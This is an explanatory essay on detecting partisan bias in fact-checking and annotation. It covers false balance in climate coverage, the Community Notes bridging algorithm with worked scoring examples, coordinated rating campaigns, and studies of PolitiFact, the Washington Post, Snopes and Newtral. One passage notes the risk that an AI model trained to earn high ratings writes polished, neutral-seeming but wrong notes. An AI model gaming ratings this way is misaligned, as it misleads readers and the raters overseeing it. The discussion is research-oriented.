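Newspaper coverage has changed since that finding, which people still cite as if it described current journalism. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, examined 17 newspapers or newspaper groups in five English-speaking countries from 2005 to 2019. Of 2,662 relevant articles, 2,397 (90%) represented the science accurately, 150 (6%) were falsely balanced and 113 (4%) denied or played down the human role. The two samples cover different papers, and the later one includes letters and editorials, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Three historically conservative titles or groups, including Canada's *National Post* and Britain's *Daily Mail*, were significantly less accurate than the rest. An annotator that corrected every inaccurate article would therefore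 have corrected those papers at a higher rate, whatever its own politics.

The usual alternative to equal space is due weight, which gives each view space in proportion to its support in reliable sources. A view with almost no support may get none. In the earlier example of nine traffic surveys against one, an annotator following this rule would report that most surveys agree and perhaps mention the exception, rather than give each side one bullet point. This rule is better for factual questions, although people can still argue about which sources are reliable. It also helps little with a new rumour that no reliable source has examined.

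Due weight is less suitable for questions about what people should do. The Boykoffs found even more balance in coverage of how to respond to global warming. ScienceBlog reported that 78% of articles gave balanced accounts of options ranging from cautious to urgent and from voluntary to mandatory. The Boykoffs count this as bias too, but that is harder to defend. Scientists can establish that warming will cause damage, but whether a government should make emission cuts compulsory also depends on how people value prosperity, liberty and the interests of later generations. The Boykoffs quote the journalist Ross Gelbspan's view that giving both sides equal weight is a proper check on bias when an issue is political or social. Many posts mix factual claims with value judgements.

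### Posts that have no truth verdict

Someone who opposes the bypass because "a quiet valley is worth more than ten minutes" is making a claim that a traffic survey can't refute. An annotator could supply facts about noise or journey times, but it couldn't correctly mark the post true or false. If the post added that the road would double the noise, the annotator could check only that claim.

Value claims also complicate the comparison of flag rates. Suppose supporters of the road make a factual claim in 80% of their posts and opponents in 40%, and a quarter of each side's factual claims are misleading. An annotator that caught every misleading claim would flag 20% of the supporters' posts and 10% of the opponents', even though the two sides' factual claims were equally reliable. A base rate should therefore count only posts that make checkable claims.

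Community Notes seems to concentrate on such posts. *Request a Note* (2025) examined posts that X users had requested notes on. Among posts that made claims, more misleading posts were more likely to get a note, and political posts were less likely to get one than other posts. This focus is a sensible use of volunteers' time, but it may leave without notes some ambiguous political posts that the people requesting notes consider urgent.

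Even for factual claims, an audit depends on its judges. If they shared the annotator's lean, they could mistake the biased annotator in the worked example for the fair one. In their review of earlier work, Atreja, Hemphill and Resnick (2022) note in *Remove, Reduce, Inform* that journalists are far from unanimous about whether news articles are false or misleading. One study they cite found that the average judgement of 16 or more lay raters was as good as the average of three journalists. A balanced panel can therefore replace a small group of experts, but averaging the answers doesn't remove the disagreement.

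### When people agree that a post is false

People who agree that a post is false can still disagree about what to do about it. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, distinguish three reasons why Democrats and Republicans might disagree about removing a post. They may disagree about whether it is false (the fact gap), they may want to keep falsehoods that help their own party (party promotion), or they may disagree about whether to remove false content at all (the preference gap).

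In the summer of 2021, the researchers showed 1,120 American partisans two false political headlines each, one that suited the participant's own party and one that suited the opposing party. Participants read that independent fact-checkers had established that both were false. The probability of wanting the platform to remove a headline was 0.69 for Democrats and 0.34 for Republicans. The probability of regarding removal as censorship was 0.29 for Democrats and 0.65 for Republicans.

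Republicans were no more inclined to remove headlines that hurt their own party than headlines that helped it. Democrats showed some party promotion, since they wanted to remove 75% of the headlines that helped Republicans but 64% of those that helped their own side. This 11-point difference was much smaller than the preference gap.

Some participants didn't believe the fact-checkers and rated about a fifth of the headlines as accurate. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with only the people who agreed that the headline was inaccurate, and Democrats were still nearly twice as likely as Republicans to want it removed. The two groups could differ in ways the researchers didn't measure, but a separate check using eight headlines that both parties considered inaccurate gave much the same result. The gap may not be permanent, since earlier research that Appel and colleagues cite found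 Democrats more protective of free speech than Republicans.

People may disagree less about attaching context to a post than about removing it, which is a much stronger step. Atreja and colleagues collected ratings of 368 news articles from equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, along with others who fitted neither group. Each rater had to search for evidence about the article before answering. In 37.0% of liberals' ratings and 35.5% of conservatives', the rater wanted a label telling readers that the article was misleading, and the researchers found no significant difference in how many articles each group wanted to act on. They found none for removal either, which seems to conflict with the headline experiment. This may be because their articles ranged from accurate to false, and both groups seldom wanted to remove anything.

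The two groups did disagree about which articles needed action, and each wanted more action on articles from the other side's sources. Raters also sometimes wanted labels on articles whose facts were right. One article described Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg consulting a printed Constitution before answering a question about the Fourteenth Amendment. The incident happened as described, although the article added a political jab. Raters gave the article an average score of 3.5 out of 7 for how misleading it was, yet 77% wanted a label, almost the same as the 78% who wanted one for a satirical article with an invented quotation from Bill Clinton, which scored 6.0.

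An annotator that follows the facts therefore still has to choose how misleading a post must be to deserve context, and that choice affects the totals even when the annotator applies the same standard to both sides. If the fair annotator in the worked example became more cautious and halved both of its flag rates, it would flag 8% of side A's posts and 5.25% of side B's. The difference would fall from 5.5 percentage points to 2.75, even though neither side had become more honest.

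## The view that agreement between opposed raters shows balance

The other two tests depend on decisions that people can dispute. A researcher testing equal treatment has to decide which topics are counterparts, and a judge testing accuracy has to decide which posts are misleading. Supporters of the agreement test think a platform can avoid both decisions by asking people who usually disagree with each other whether they find a note helpful. If people on both sides do, loyalty to one side can't explain the note's approval.

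This view appeals to companies that would rather not rule on political questions. On its policy page *Community Notes*, Meta rejects the role of arbiter of truth and leaves users to write and rate the notes.

The method began at Twitter. In *Birdwatch*, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) looked for a way to select notes that inform readers and that people of different politics find helpful. The pilot had displayed a note if at least 84% of its ratings were favourable, a threshold that is easy to reach if nearly all the raters come from one political side.

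### How the algorithm scores a note

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The algorithm tries to reproduce every rating with one formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

The global term, μ, is the same for every rating and accounts for raters' general tendency to approve of notes. The rater term, i_u, accounts for how lenient or harsh a particular rater is. The viewpoint factors, f_u and f_n, place the rater and the note on a line with zero in the middle. Their product is positive and raises the predicted rating when both are on the same side of zero, and it lowers the rating when they are on opposite sides. The note term, i_n, covers the approval that the other terms don't explain and serves as the note's score.

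Nobody tells the algorithm who is conservative or progressive. It estimates all these numbers from the ratings alone, by adjusting them until this total is as small as possible:

sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (μ² + sum of all i_u² and i_n²) + 0.03 × (sum of all f_u² and f_n²)

The first part is the prediction error. The rest is a penalty on large values, which stops the algorithm from explaining a few ratings with extreme numbers. The penalty on the note term is five times the penalty on the viewpoint factors, so when viewpoint and quality could explain a rating equally well, the algorithm attributes it mostly to viewpoint. Wojcik and colleagues chose the heavier penalty on the note term because they considered it worse to display a bad note than to miss a good one.

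The imbalance matters most when a note has few raters. A note needs at least five ratings to get a status. Suppose five supporters of the bypass road, all at +1 on the line, rate a note as helpful, μ is 0.2, and none of the five is unusually lenient. That leaves 0.8 of each rating to explain, and without any opponents among the raters, the note's quality and its viewpoint would explain it equally well. The best fit gives 0.13 to the note term and 0.66 to the note's viewpoint factor. With equal penalties, each would get about 0.40, and the five supporters could almost get the note displayed by themselves.

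In the 2022 version, a note became "Currently Rated Helpful" at a score of 0.40 or more and "Currently Rated Not Helpful" at −0.08 or less. Notes in between stayed at "Needs More Ratings". X has since added other models and checks, but 0.40 is still the basic threshold in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, which tested the open-source code in 2025.

### Why 65% approval can beat 80%

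Suppose 100 residents of the bypass town rate two notes. Eighty support the road and are at +1, and 20 oppose it and are at −1. As before, μ is 0.2 and the rater terms are zero. Every supporter finds Note P helpful and every opponent finds it unhelpful. Note Q is found helpful by 52 supporters and 13 opponents, which is 65% of each group.

For Note P, the formula has to produce a rating of 1 for supporters and 0 for opponents:

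Supporters: 0.2 + i_n + f_n = 1

Opponents: 0.2 + i_n − f_n = 0

Adding the two lines gives 0.4 + 2i_n = 1, so i_n is 0.30 and f_n is 0.50. For Note Q, both groups' average rating is 0.65, so f_n is zero and i_n is 0.65 − 0.2, or 0.45. With this many ratings, the penalties change the results by less than 0.01.

| | Note P | Note Q |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters who find it helpful | 80 of 80 | 52 of 80 |
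| Opponents who find it helpful | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Overall approval | 80% | 65% |
| Viewpoint factor | 0.50 | 0 |
| Score | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Reaches 0.40 | No | Yes |

*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) explains the score another way, as roughly the average rating after subtracting the part due to viewpoint, the rater's leniency and the global term. For Note P, that leaves 0.30 for every rater on either side.

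More supporters would not raise Note P's score. If 90 supporters and 10 opponents had rated it along the same lines, its approval would have been 90%, enough to pass the old 84% rule, but its score would still have been 0.30.

### The filter for one-sided support

A note can reach 0.40 and still appeal much more to one side. Suppose the two camps are closer together, at +0.5 and −0.5, and a note gets the approval of every supporter and 40% of opponents. Its score of 0.50 is high enough, but its viewpoint factor of 0.60 would keep X from displaying it. According to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), X's basic rule also requires a viewpoint factor between −0.5 and 0.5.

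*Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) describes the same filter in the current system, along with minimum levels of net helpful ratings and separate models for particular topics and groups. All these models still represent viewpoint with a single number. Meta started with X's code but has changed the calculation. It now measures helpfulness and consensus separately and then combines them, according to its *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), a submission to its Oversight Board.

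### Whether the viewpoint factor tracks politics

The line could in principle represent anything that divides raters, such as whether they like long notes. In that case, agreement across it would not be evidence of political balance.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries*, tested this by fitting the formula to 133 million ratings. They separately estimated the politics of X accounts using the members of parliament each account followed and an expert survey of parties. In the United States, 95.0% of the notes on posts by Republican members of Congress were on one side of zero, and 94.6% of those on posts by Democratic members were on the other.

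The match was looser for ordinary American accounts. Ranking two randomly chosen notes, one from each side of zero, by the political positions of the posts' authors would give the right order 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Across 13 countries, ranking by each country's main political division gave the right order 81% of the time on average, ranging from 73% in Israel to 85% in Poland. In some countries, including Japan and Brazil, the line also partly reflected hostility to elites and institutions.

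This is good evidence that bridging usually requires agreement across a political divide, but it leaves open whether one viewpoint factor is enough. Wojcik and colleagues had found that a second factor added little, but they had only about 124,000 ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the formula to 212.9 million ratings and found that a second factor improved predictions of ratings they had held back. In a fuller test on a later release of X's data, with 55.7 million ratings, the second factor improved predictions about a quarter as much as the first, and a third factor added almost nothing.

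They interpret the first factor as left against right and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. They chose the second label by judgement, based on the topics at the extremes, COVID and Ukraine. To check that the second factor reflected more than those two topics, they estimated raters' positions from eight other topics only. These positions still helped to predict which raters would approve of which COVID and Ukraine notes. However, the second factor from this test only weakly matched the one they labelled institutional trust.

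X seldom displays notes that divide people along the second line, even when left and right agree about them. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that caused little political division, X displayed 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the second line, but 11.7% of those that caused the most. Adding a second factor to the formula would not be enough to get the hidden notes displayed, because their scores stay low in a two-factor fit too. Some of them may be less helpful. But if "people who usually disagree" is supposed to include people who disagree about whether to believe official statistics, X's single line represents them poorly.

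### Whether readers agree with the raters

Wojcik and colleagues also showed notes to random samples of Twitter users who were not contributors. In December 2021, users who saw a note selected by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than users who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes selected by the old 84% rule. Compared with the alternatives, bridging raised the share of users who found the notes helpful by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans.

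The 41% reduction is probably an overestimate, because the researchers used the same survey to choose the algorithm. In a new survey in April 2022, the reduction was 26%, although that survey included notes that scored too low for display. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, which supports the agreement test. But nearly 80% of Democrats found the selected notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans, so agreement among opposed contributors doesn't guarantee similar approval from opposed readers.

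### Contested posts that get no note

Note P scored 0.30 because one side loved it and the other rejected it. It would get the same score whether it was propaganda for the road or an accurate correction that opponents didn't want to accept.

If one camp votes down every correction of its own side, the displayed notes can become one-sided even though the formula treats both sides the same. If supporters of the road did this, an accurate correction of an opponent that both camps approved would score 0.80 and appear. With the same numbers as above, an equally accurate correction of a supporter would score 0.30 and stay hidden. An imbalance in displayed notes could therefore come from the posts, the volunteers who write the notes, or one camp's refusal to approve corrections of its own side.

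Political notes remain unresolved more often. Among the notes Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined that called a post misleading, 11.97% reached helpful status, 2.81% were rejected and 85.22% remained unresolved. In the United States, 39.0% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation reached helpful status, compared with 6.0% of notes about presidential candidates and parties and 5.5% of notes about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict.

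Many political notes may deserve to fail, so a low rate is not in itself a fault. De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) examined this more directly in *The trust-consensus paradox*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation. They reviewed the 25 notes about the 2024 US elections that had attracted the most votes. They judged 11 to be accurate, necessary and consistent with X's standards, but X had displayed only two of the 25. The sample is small and the verdicts are the analysts' own, so the review gives examples of good notes not being displayed but doesn't estimate how often this happens.

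Defenders reply that a missing note is less harmful than a bad one. A note that only one side accepts may not persuade the people who believe the post, and could reduce their trust in the programme. De la Fuente and colleagues found support for Community Notes across the political spectrum and suspect that displaying more notes on divisive subjects would weaken it. This is a reasonable defence of the rule as a way to keep trust, but a weaker defence of its balance, because readers see only the notes that appear and may assume that posts without notes are sound.

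Defenders can also point out that X never meant notes to replace fact-checkers, who can publish without the raters' consent. The two methods can complement each other. In the United States, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 21.3% of notes citing a professional fact-check reached helpful status, compared with 15.2% of all notes. The rate was 26.9% when the algorithm placed the contributor citing the fact-check on the right. So raters who disagree politically may respond to the same evidence, although notes with fact-checks may also concern claims that are easier to settle.

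### Slant that no rater objects to

Agreement can't reveal an error that both sides share. If supporters and opponents of the bypass both trust a council forecast that overstates traffic, both will give a high rating to a note that repeats the forecast. Opposed raters check a note independently only where their opposition leads them to examine different things.

Li and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that an AI model trained to earn high ratings might learn to write notes that seem neutral and well supported but are wrong. Raters on either side are less likely to look for mistakes in a more polished note.

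Raters miss some weaknesses in sources. De la Fuente and colleagues found dozens of references to Kremlin-affiliated propaganda sites in notes with helpful status. Some of those notes may have cited the sites only to show what they had published, and the total is tiny compared with the whole programme. The researchers also cite a study that found notes on vaccine misinformation to be accurate 97% of the time. Agreement therefore seems to favour accurate notes, at least on that topic, but only indirectly, so auditors still have to check whether notes are true.

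Each rater also judges one note at a time, so both camps might approve every note even if only one side's posts got caveats about small samples. Someone would notice that slant only by comparing the notes, as in the equal-treatment test.

The test leaves out posts for which nobody proposed a note. Contributors choose what to write about, and Andreou and Sirivianos found that 71.2% of notes fell on their author's own side of the political line, compared with the 50% expected by chance. According to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 1% of the people allowed to write notes had written 31.2% of them by March 2025, and users had requested notes on 1.91 million posts, most of which never got a proposal. Raters from both camps could approve every note even if contributors had mostly chosen to correct one side's false posts. The raters' agreement therefore does not fully explain the 2.3-to-1 ratio of flagged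 Republican to Democratic posts.

### Who does the rating

The two ends of the line depend on who takes part. If everyone who rated notes in the bypass town supported the road, the algorithm might place those who wanted faster journeys at one end and those who wanted construction jobs at the other. Agreement between them would count as bridging, even though no opponents of the road had rated the notes. Nothing this extreme happens on X, where the line tracks national politics. But contributors volunteer, and X does not report their politics, so nobody can tell whether the two ends represent the two halves of the public.

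The algorithm also excludes some raters. The 2022 version gave notes a provisional status, then compared each rater's early ratings with those results. It excluded raters whose ratings matched less than 66% of the time, as well as people who had written too many poorly rated notes, and ran the calculation again. These rules removed roughly half of the raters and half of the ratings. They were meant to keep out careless and malicious people, and raters could not pass by copying the published results, because only ratings made before publication counted. But people who consistently disagree with the consensus also lose their influence over it, even if they are right.

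A smaller number of organised people can have the opposite effect. The 2025 study of X's open-source code used simulated ratings and found that small coordinated groups could suppress helpful notes. Real cases look similar, although it is hard to prove what caused a note to disappear. Columbia Journalism Review described an account called Shadow of Ezra that asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote against a note on one of its posts. The note had gained helpful status within about three hours and lost it after about a day. De la Fuente and colleagues found no strong evidence that foreign influence operations had successfully manipulated the programme.

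Notes can also go undisplayed because too few people rate them, even if no one disagrees about them. Greek-language notes typically had 19 ratings each, compared with 37 for notes worldwide, and X displayed 7.76% of the Greek notes, compared with 10.85% worldwide. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate rose to 11.68%, so the shortage of raters appears to explain the gap.

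Defenders reasonably reply that raters' biases may not be fixed, since the scoring rule could change how people rate. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared the months before and after Twitter adopted bridging on 28 February 2022. Contributors became less clearly divided into two camps, even among those active in both periods. Twitter had told them in a banner that majority rule was over, so they may have started to judge notes by whether the other side could accept them.

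The rule change coincided with other changes, including growth in the number of contributors, so it may not have caused the whole shift. Contributors also became harsher, with the share of negative interactions rising from 32% to 39%. Bertani and colleagues suggest one reason is that new contributors have to match the eventual consensus before they can write notes, and spotting a flaw takes less effort than confirming a note's sources. If so, some raters are partly predicting what others will decide, and their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements.

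Ten outside evaluators also scored 160 notes from the two periods. The later notes averaged 28.8 and the earlier ones 15.5, but the difference was not statistically significant. Bridging classified fewer notes than majority rule would have, and the researchers leave the platform to choose between wider coverage and broader agreement. Outsiders can at least hold X to that choice, because it publishes all contributions daily and lets anyone inspect the ranking code. An auditor can therefore examine the notes that failed as well as those readers saw, and check whether accurate corrections of one side failed more often.

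## Whether professional fact-checkers choose their targets by party

Unlike X, professional fact-checkers publish only the checks they complete, so outsiders can't see which claims they passed over. American conservatives have long suspected that fact-checkers, for political reasons, look harder for Republican falsehoods than for Democratic ones.

### Ostermeier's tally

In 2011, Eric Ostermeier of the University of Minnesota counted the statements that PolitiFact had rated between January 2010 and January 2011. He reported on the university's Smart Politics site that PolitiFact had rated almost as many statements by current and former Democratic officeholders (179) as by Republican ones (191). But Republicans received 74 of the 98 ratings of False or Pants on Fire, and Democrats received 22. These were the lowest two of PolitiFact's six ratings, with Pants on Fire reserved for ridiculous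 claims.

Critics usually quote this result as three to one, but the ratio depends on which ratings count as false.

| Ratings counted as false | Republican statements | Democratic statements | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| False and Pants on Fire | 39% | 12% | 3.2 |
| The same plus Barely True | 53% | 25% | 2.2 |
| The same plus Half True | 69% | 58% | 1.2 |

The ratio drops in the last row because PolitiFact rated a third of the Democratic statements Half True, compared with 16% of the Republican ones. The shares rated True were about the same for both parties, at 15% and 16%.

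The even split in attention doesn't rule out biased selection. Suppose supporters and opponents of the bypass road each make 200 checkable claims, of which 40 are false. A newspaper checks 50 claims from each camp, but it picks 20 of the supporters' false claims and only six of the opponents'. Even if every verdict is correct, 40% of the supporters' checked claims are false, compared with 12% of the opponents'. This gap almost exactly matches the one in the table's first row. The newspaper could also get those figures from a representative sample if supporters made false claims that much more often.

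Ostermeier acknowledged that Republicans might have said more false things. He complained that PolitiFact explained how it rated statements but not how it picked them. Bill Adair, its founding editor, had compared its tables of each politician's ratings to the career statistics on a baseball card. But a batting average covers all of a player's official at-bats, whereas PolitiFact's tables covered only the statements it chose to rate.

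A reader who commented under the article suggested that bias would show in widely heard Democratic falsehoods that PolitiFact had repeatedly ignored, or in different rating standards for the two parties. The tally can't reveal bias in selection, because it doesn't list ignored claims, or bias in rating, because it has no independent verdict on the claims PolitiFact rated.

### How fact-checkers say they choose

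Adair said in 2009 that PolitiFact's staff check things they are curious about and claims by politicians or talk show hosts that they think are wrong. But after Ostermeier's article, he said that PolitiFact relies on news judgement and picks claims that would make readers wonder whether they were true. *Partisan Targets of Media Fact-checking* (Farnsworth and Lichter, 2019) quotes this reply and adds that PolitiFact also requires claims to be newsworthy, verifiable and significant. Glenn Kessler, who wrote the Washington Post's Fact Checker column, said he paid little attention to party and took about a third of his subjects from readers' suggestions.

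None of these criteria mentions party, but each could still favor one side. An editor who finds one side's claims more doubtful will be curious about more of them, and readers who send in suggestions may lean toward one party. Uscinski and Butler argued in 2013 that fact-checkers' choices are subjective, particularly about what to check, according to *Why Us and not Them?* (Andreottola and Louis-Sidois, 2025), an economics paper on fact-checkers' motives.

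News judgement also leads fact-checkers to focus on powerful people. In *When politicians make claims, we are journalists*, Gonzalez, Mota and Stremlau (2026) found through interviews and a survey that fact-checkers see themselves as journalists committed to scrutinising political elites. If so, prominent politicians should attract the most checks, whatever their party.

### Prominence and party in Congress

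The best test of that idea is *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans* (Greene, Pisharody and colleagues, 2024), which counts how many times PolitiFact checked each member of the US Congress in each year from 2018 to 2021. It includes members whom PolitiFact never checked. Earlier researchers had often looked only at politicians with at least one check, so they couldn't show who was never checked. The 2,170 observations, one per member per year, average 0.38 checks.

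They then estimated whether Republicans received more fact-checks than comparable Democrats. They adjusted for leadership positions, mentions in Associated Press stories, Facebook followers and posts, years in Congress, and whether PolitiFact had an office in the member's state. They also adjusted for how toxic a member's posts were and how often the member linked to low-quality news sites.

Being a Republican was associated with 0.03 more checks a year, which was not statistically significant. Leaders, a group that included members who had run for president in 2016 or 2020, received about two more checks a year than other members. Members whom the Associated Press mentioned more often also received more checks. A fifth of the members received 90% of all checks, and most received none. Bernie Sanders received more than all the members from 22 states combined.

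This is strong evidence against a large party bias in the number of checks. It can't exclude a small one, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.09 fewer checks a year for Republicans to 0.16 more, which is about two-fifths of the average member's rate. The researchers also adjusted for low-quality links, so if PolitiFact checked Republicans more because they shared more unreliable material, that would not count as party bias. This is reasonable if the ratings of news sites are fair.

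The larger limitation is that the researchers counted fact-checks but not their verdicts. PolitiFact could check a Republican and a Democrat ten times each and still pick the Republican's worst claims and the Democrat's best. Greene and colleagues note that they did not test whether the parties got equal ratings for equally accurate statements.

### Why other counts favour one party

Other researchers have found many more checks of Republicans than of Democrats. Andreottola and Louis-Sidois counted about 2,200 PolitiFact checks of Republican statements and 1,200 of Democratic ones between January 2009 and January 2013. In *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?*, Chuai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) identified 8,053 statements by Republican politicians and 5,640 by Democratic ones among PolitiFact's checks from 2008 to 2023.

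These totals don't contradict the result for Congress. They include presidents, candidates and other politicians outside Congress, and a few famous people can dominate them. The totals measure how much scrutiny each party received, while Greene and colleagues asked whether equally prominent members of Congress from different parties received different amounts. A party whose most talked-about politicians are checked dozens of times can have a much higher total even if party doesn't affect anyone's chances of being checked.

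Including a single president in the count can change whether fact-checkers appear to choose their targets by party. Farnsworth and Lichter examined 212 checks by PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker from 20 January to 26 June 2013, the first five months of Barack Obama's second term. They did not adjust for politicians' prominence, but they counted Obama separately.

| Whose statements are counted | Republican | Democratic |
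|---|---|---|
| Politicians other than Obama | 86 | 49 |
| Politicians including Obama | 86 | 88 |
| Politicians and allied groups | 109 | 97 |

Someone who leaves out the president would report that fact-checkers targeted Republicans almost twice as often. Someone who includes him would find no difference.

Including Obama matters just as much for the ratings. PolitiFact rated 53% of Republican statements mostly false or worse, compared with 31% for Democrats other than Obama and 23% for Obama. The corresponding figures at the Post were 62%, 57% and 18%. Farnsworth and Lichter found a statistically significant difference at PolitiFact but not at the Post, and concluded that the Post was more balanced. When Obama is grouped with the other Democrats, however, the gap between the parties is 25 percentage points at PolitiFact and 22 at the Post. The Post's gap may have missed significance mainly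 because its sample was smaller. The Post looks much more balanced only when Obama is excluded, which reduces its gap to five points.

With samples this small, one legislator can also shift the result. Michele Bachmann, a Republican congresswoman, received eight of the 31 worst ratings that the two outlets gave to Republicans and their allies.

The political calendar also matters. In the first half of 2012, while Republicans were choosing a presidential candidate, Kessler rated Republican statements in 80 columns and Democratic ones in 56. In the second half of that period, after the contest was effectively over, he rated Republicans in 34 and Democrats in 31. But the gap in ratings hardly changed. Over the six months, Republicans averaged 2.5 Pinocchios, the Post's measure of dishonesty, and Democrats averaged 2.11. After the contest, the averages were 2.47 and 2.13. The primaries therefore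 seem to explain why Kessler checked Republicans more often, but not why he rated them more harshly.

Chuai and colleagues instead looked at which politicians were mentioned in 35,014 statements checked by the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes. Compared with true statements, false ones had 88% higher odds of mentioning Democrats and 27% lower odds of mentioning Republicans, after adjusting for the year, the fact-checker, the length of the statement and the time until the next election. Many false statements attack the politicians they name, so a correction often defends the person mentioned, and these results don't mean that fact-checkers were harsher on Democrats. The researchers conclude that the false statements tended to favour Republicans, but they don't call this bias, because Republicans may spread more of the falsehoods that need checking.

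### Whether checkers rate the same claims alike

Comparing two organisations' verdicts on the same claim is one way to separate how they rate claims from how they choose them. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) did this with PolitiFact and the Post's Fact Checker. According to Lee and colleagues, the sample consisted of 1,178 PolitiFact checks and 325 Post checks of statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential race, from September 2013 to November 2016. Only about one in ten statements appeared in both, but the overlap could not have been much above a quarter even if PolitiFact had checked everything the Post did, because the Post checked far fewer statements.

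An earlier version of Lim's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 for statements that both fact-checkers rated. Kappa is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Lim considered 0.52 much too low by social science standards. In the published version, she reports that the two fact-checkers did fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths but worse on the ambiguous statements in between. Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, conceded in its coverage of the study that assigning a rating is an editorial method, not a scientific one.

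A larger comparison found more agreement between fact-checkers. In *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) used software to match 11,639 checks by Snopes with 10,710 by PolitiFact, from January 2016 to August 2022. They found 749 matching claims, about 6.5% of the total, and the two organisations gave identical ratings to 521 of them. The researchers read the other 228 and found only one real contradiction, which concerned whether Ben Carson, a Republican politician, had meant only immigrants when he wrote that anyone involved in voter fraud should lose their citizenship.

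The claim of a single contradiction somewhat overstates how well the fact-checkers agreed. In 98 cases the difference came from Snopes' extra categories, such as "miscaptioned", and in 57 the claims weren't really the same. In another 59, the organisations had focused on different aspects of a claim. For example, when members of Congress were said to have given themselves a 21% pay rise, Snopes rated the claim False, while PolitiFact rated it Mostly False because members' office budgets had gone up. These differences are small, but a checker who consistently chose the focus more favourable to one party would produce differences like them.

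Two organisations can also check much the same claims when they follow the same politician closely. Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, studied statements that Donald Trump made as president and found that the Washington Post had checked 77.4% of the false or misleading statements that PolitiFact had. The two agreed moderately on how deceptive the statements were and almost completely on whether they were false. When the researchers cross-checked other sources and the first 100 days of Joe Biden's presidency, they found no sign that ideology had an effect. Low overlap therefore seems to result more from how many claims each organisation checks and whom it follows than from disagreement about facts.

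If both organisations leaned the same way, their agreement would not reveal it. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) avoided both this problem and the problem of selection in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*. Facebook's algorithms had already flagged the 207 articles in their study, so the fact-checkers did not choose them. Three professionals researched each article, and 1,128 ordinary Americans rated the headlines and opening sentences. The average ratings of small groups with equal numbers from each political side matched the professionals' average about as closely as the professionals' ratings matched one another.

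This makes a large party bias in rating unlikely, at least for news articles. There could still be a modest bias, since two sets of ratings can correlate even if one is slightly harsher on conservative articles. But the evidence on rating is much better than the evidence on selection, where nobody has managed to hold the choice of claims constant.

### A Spanish newsroom

In *Can we detect bias in political fact-checking?* (2023), Fernández-Roldán, Elías and colleagues coded all 313 checks of Spanish politicians that Newtral, a major fact-checker, published between October 2018 and October 2019. Newtral rated 33% of the governing Socialists' checked statements False, compared with 53% for the conservative People's Party and 54% for the liberal Ciudadanos. Both differences remained significant after the researchers adjusted for the politician's gender and for whether the check relied on statistics.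 The left-wing party Podemos, at 43%, did not differ significantly from the Socialists.

The researchers treat these differences as a first sign of bias, assuming that mainstream parties are equally accurate, which they did not test. They also assume that Newtral applied its method consistently, but when they interviewed seven journalists who had written nearly 70% of the checks, they found that it did not. A senior colleague drew up a daily agenda of political events, and the journalists listened for doubtful claims and added them to a shared platform. An editor then picked the most interesting ones. Newtral had no written rules for separating "misleading" from "false", and some of the journalists moved a claim from one to the other if they thought the politician knew it was untrue. One said that "you're always looking for the lie", though a surprising truth could also be interesting.

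The researchers conclude that the ratings reflect loose journalistic decisions more than a systematic bias. That explanation is incomplete, because purely random decisions would not keep favouring the same party. According to the interviews, the journalists divided the parties, or the left and the right, among themselves during election campaigns. If the journalist covering the People's Party were stricter than the one covering the Socialists, the ratings would differ by party even without any political motive.

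*Checking the fact-checker. Political verification practices and partisan bias in Newtral (Spain)* covers a longer period at the same organisation, from October 2018 to October 2022. It found that Newtral's verdicts did not differ significantly between parties, but that Newtral had paid more attention to statements from the People's Party. The earlier result may therefore have been specific to one year and a small team.

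The Socialists were in government during the first study, and the Democrats held the White House during Ostermeier's tally and Farnsworth and Lichter's study. A governing party may be more careful because it has officials who can check its figures, and its opponents have more reason to make dramatic accusations. If this explained everything, the American pattern should have reversed when Trump became president. In the one relevant comparison, Chuai and colleagues found that the imbalance in how often false statements mentioned each party instead grew stronger under Trump.

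### Inferring motives from the totals

Andreottola and Louis-Sidois asked which motives could produce PolitiFact's totals. In their data, which count Half True as false, PolitiFact rated 69% of Republican statements and 56% of Democratic ones false. In their model, two politicians each offer voters a fact, and a politician who has no true fact can invent one. A fact-checker then examines one of the two claims. A politician caught inventing a fact loses the election and also suffers a "shame cost", such as damage to her reputation.

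Suppose the fact-checker only wants to catch falsehoods and doesn't care whose they are. If Republicans lied more, he would check only them. They would then stop lying, and checking them would no longer be worthwhile. The process settles down only when he has no reason to prefer either target:

value of catching a Democrat × chance that the Democrat's claim is false = value of catching a Republican × chance that the Republican's claim is false

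For a neutral checker, the two values are equal, so the chances must be equal too. PolitiFact found a higher share of false claims among Republicans, so the researchers conclude it was not neutral in this sense.

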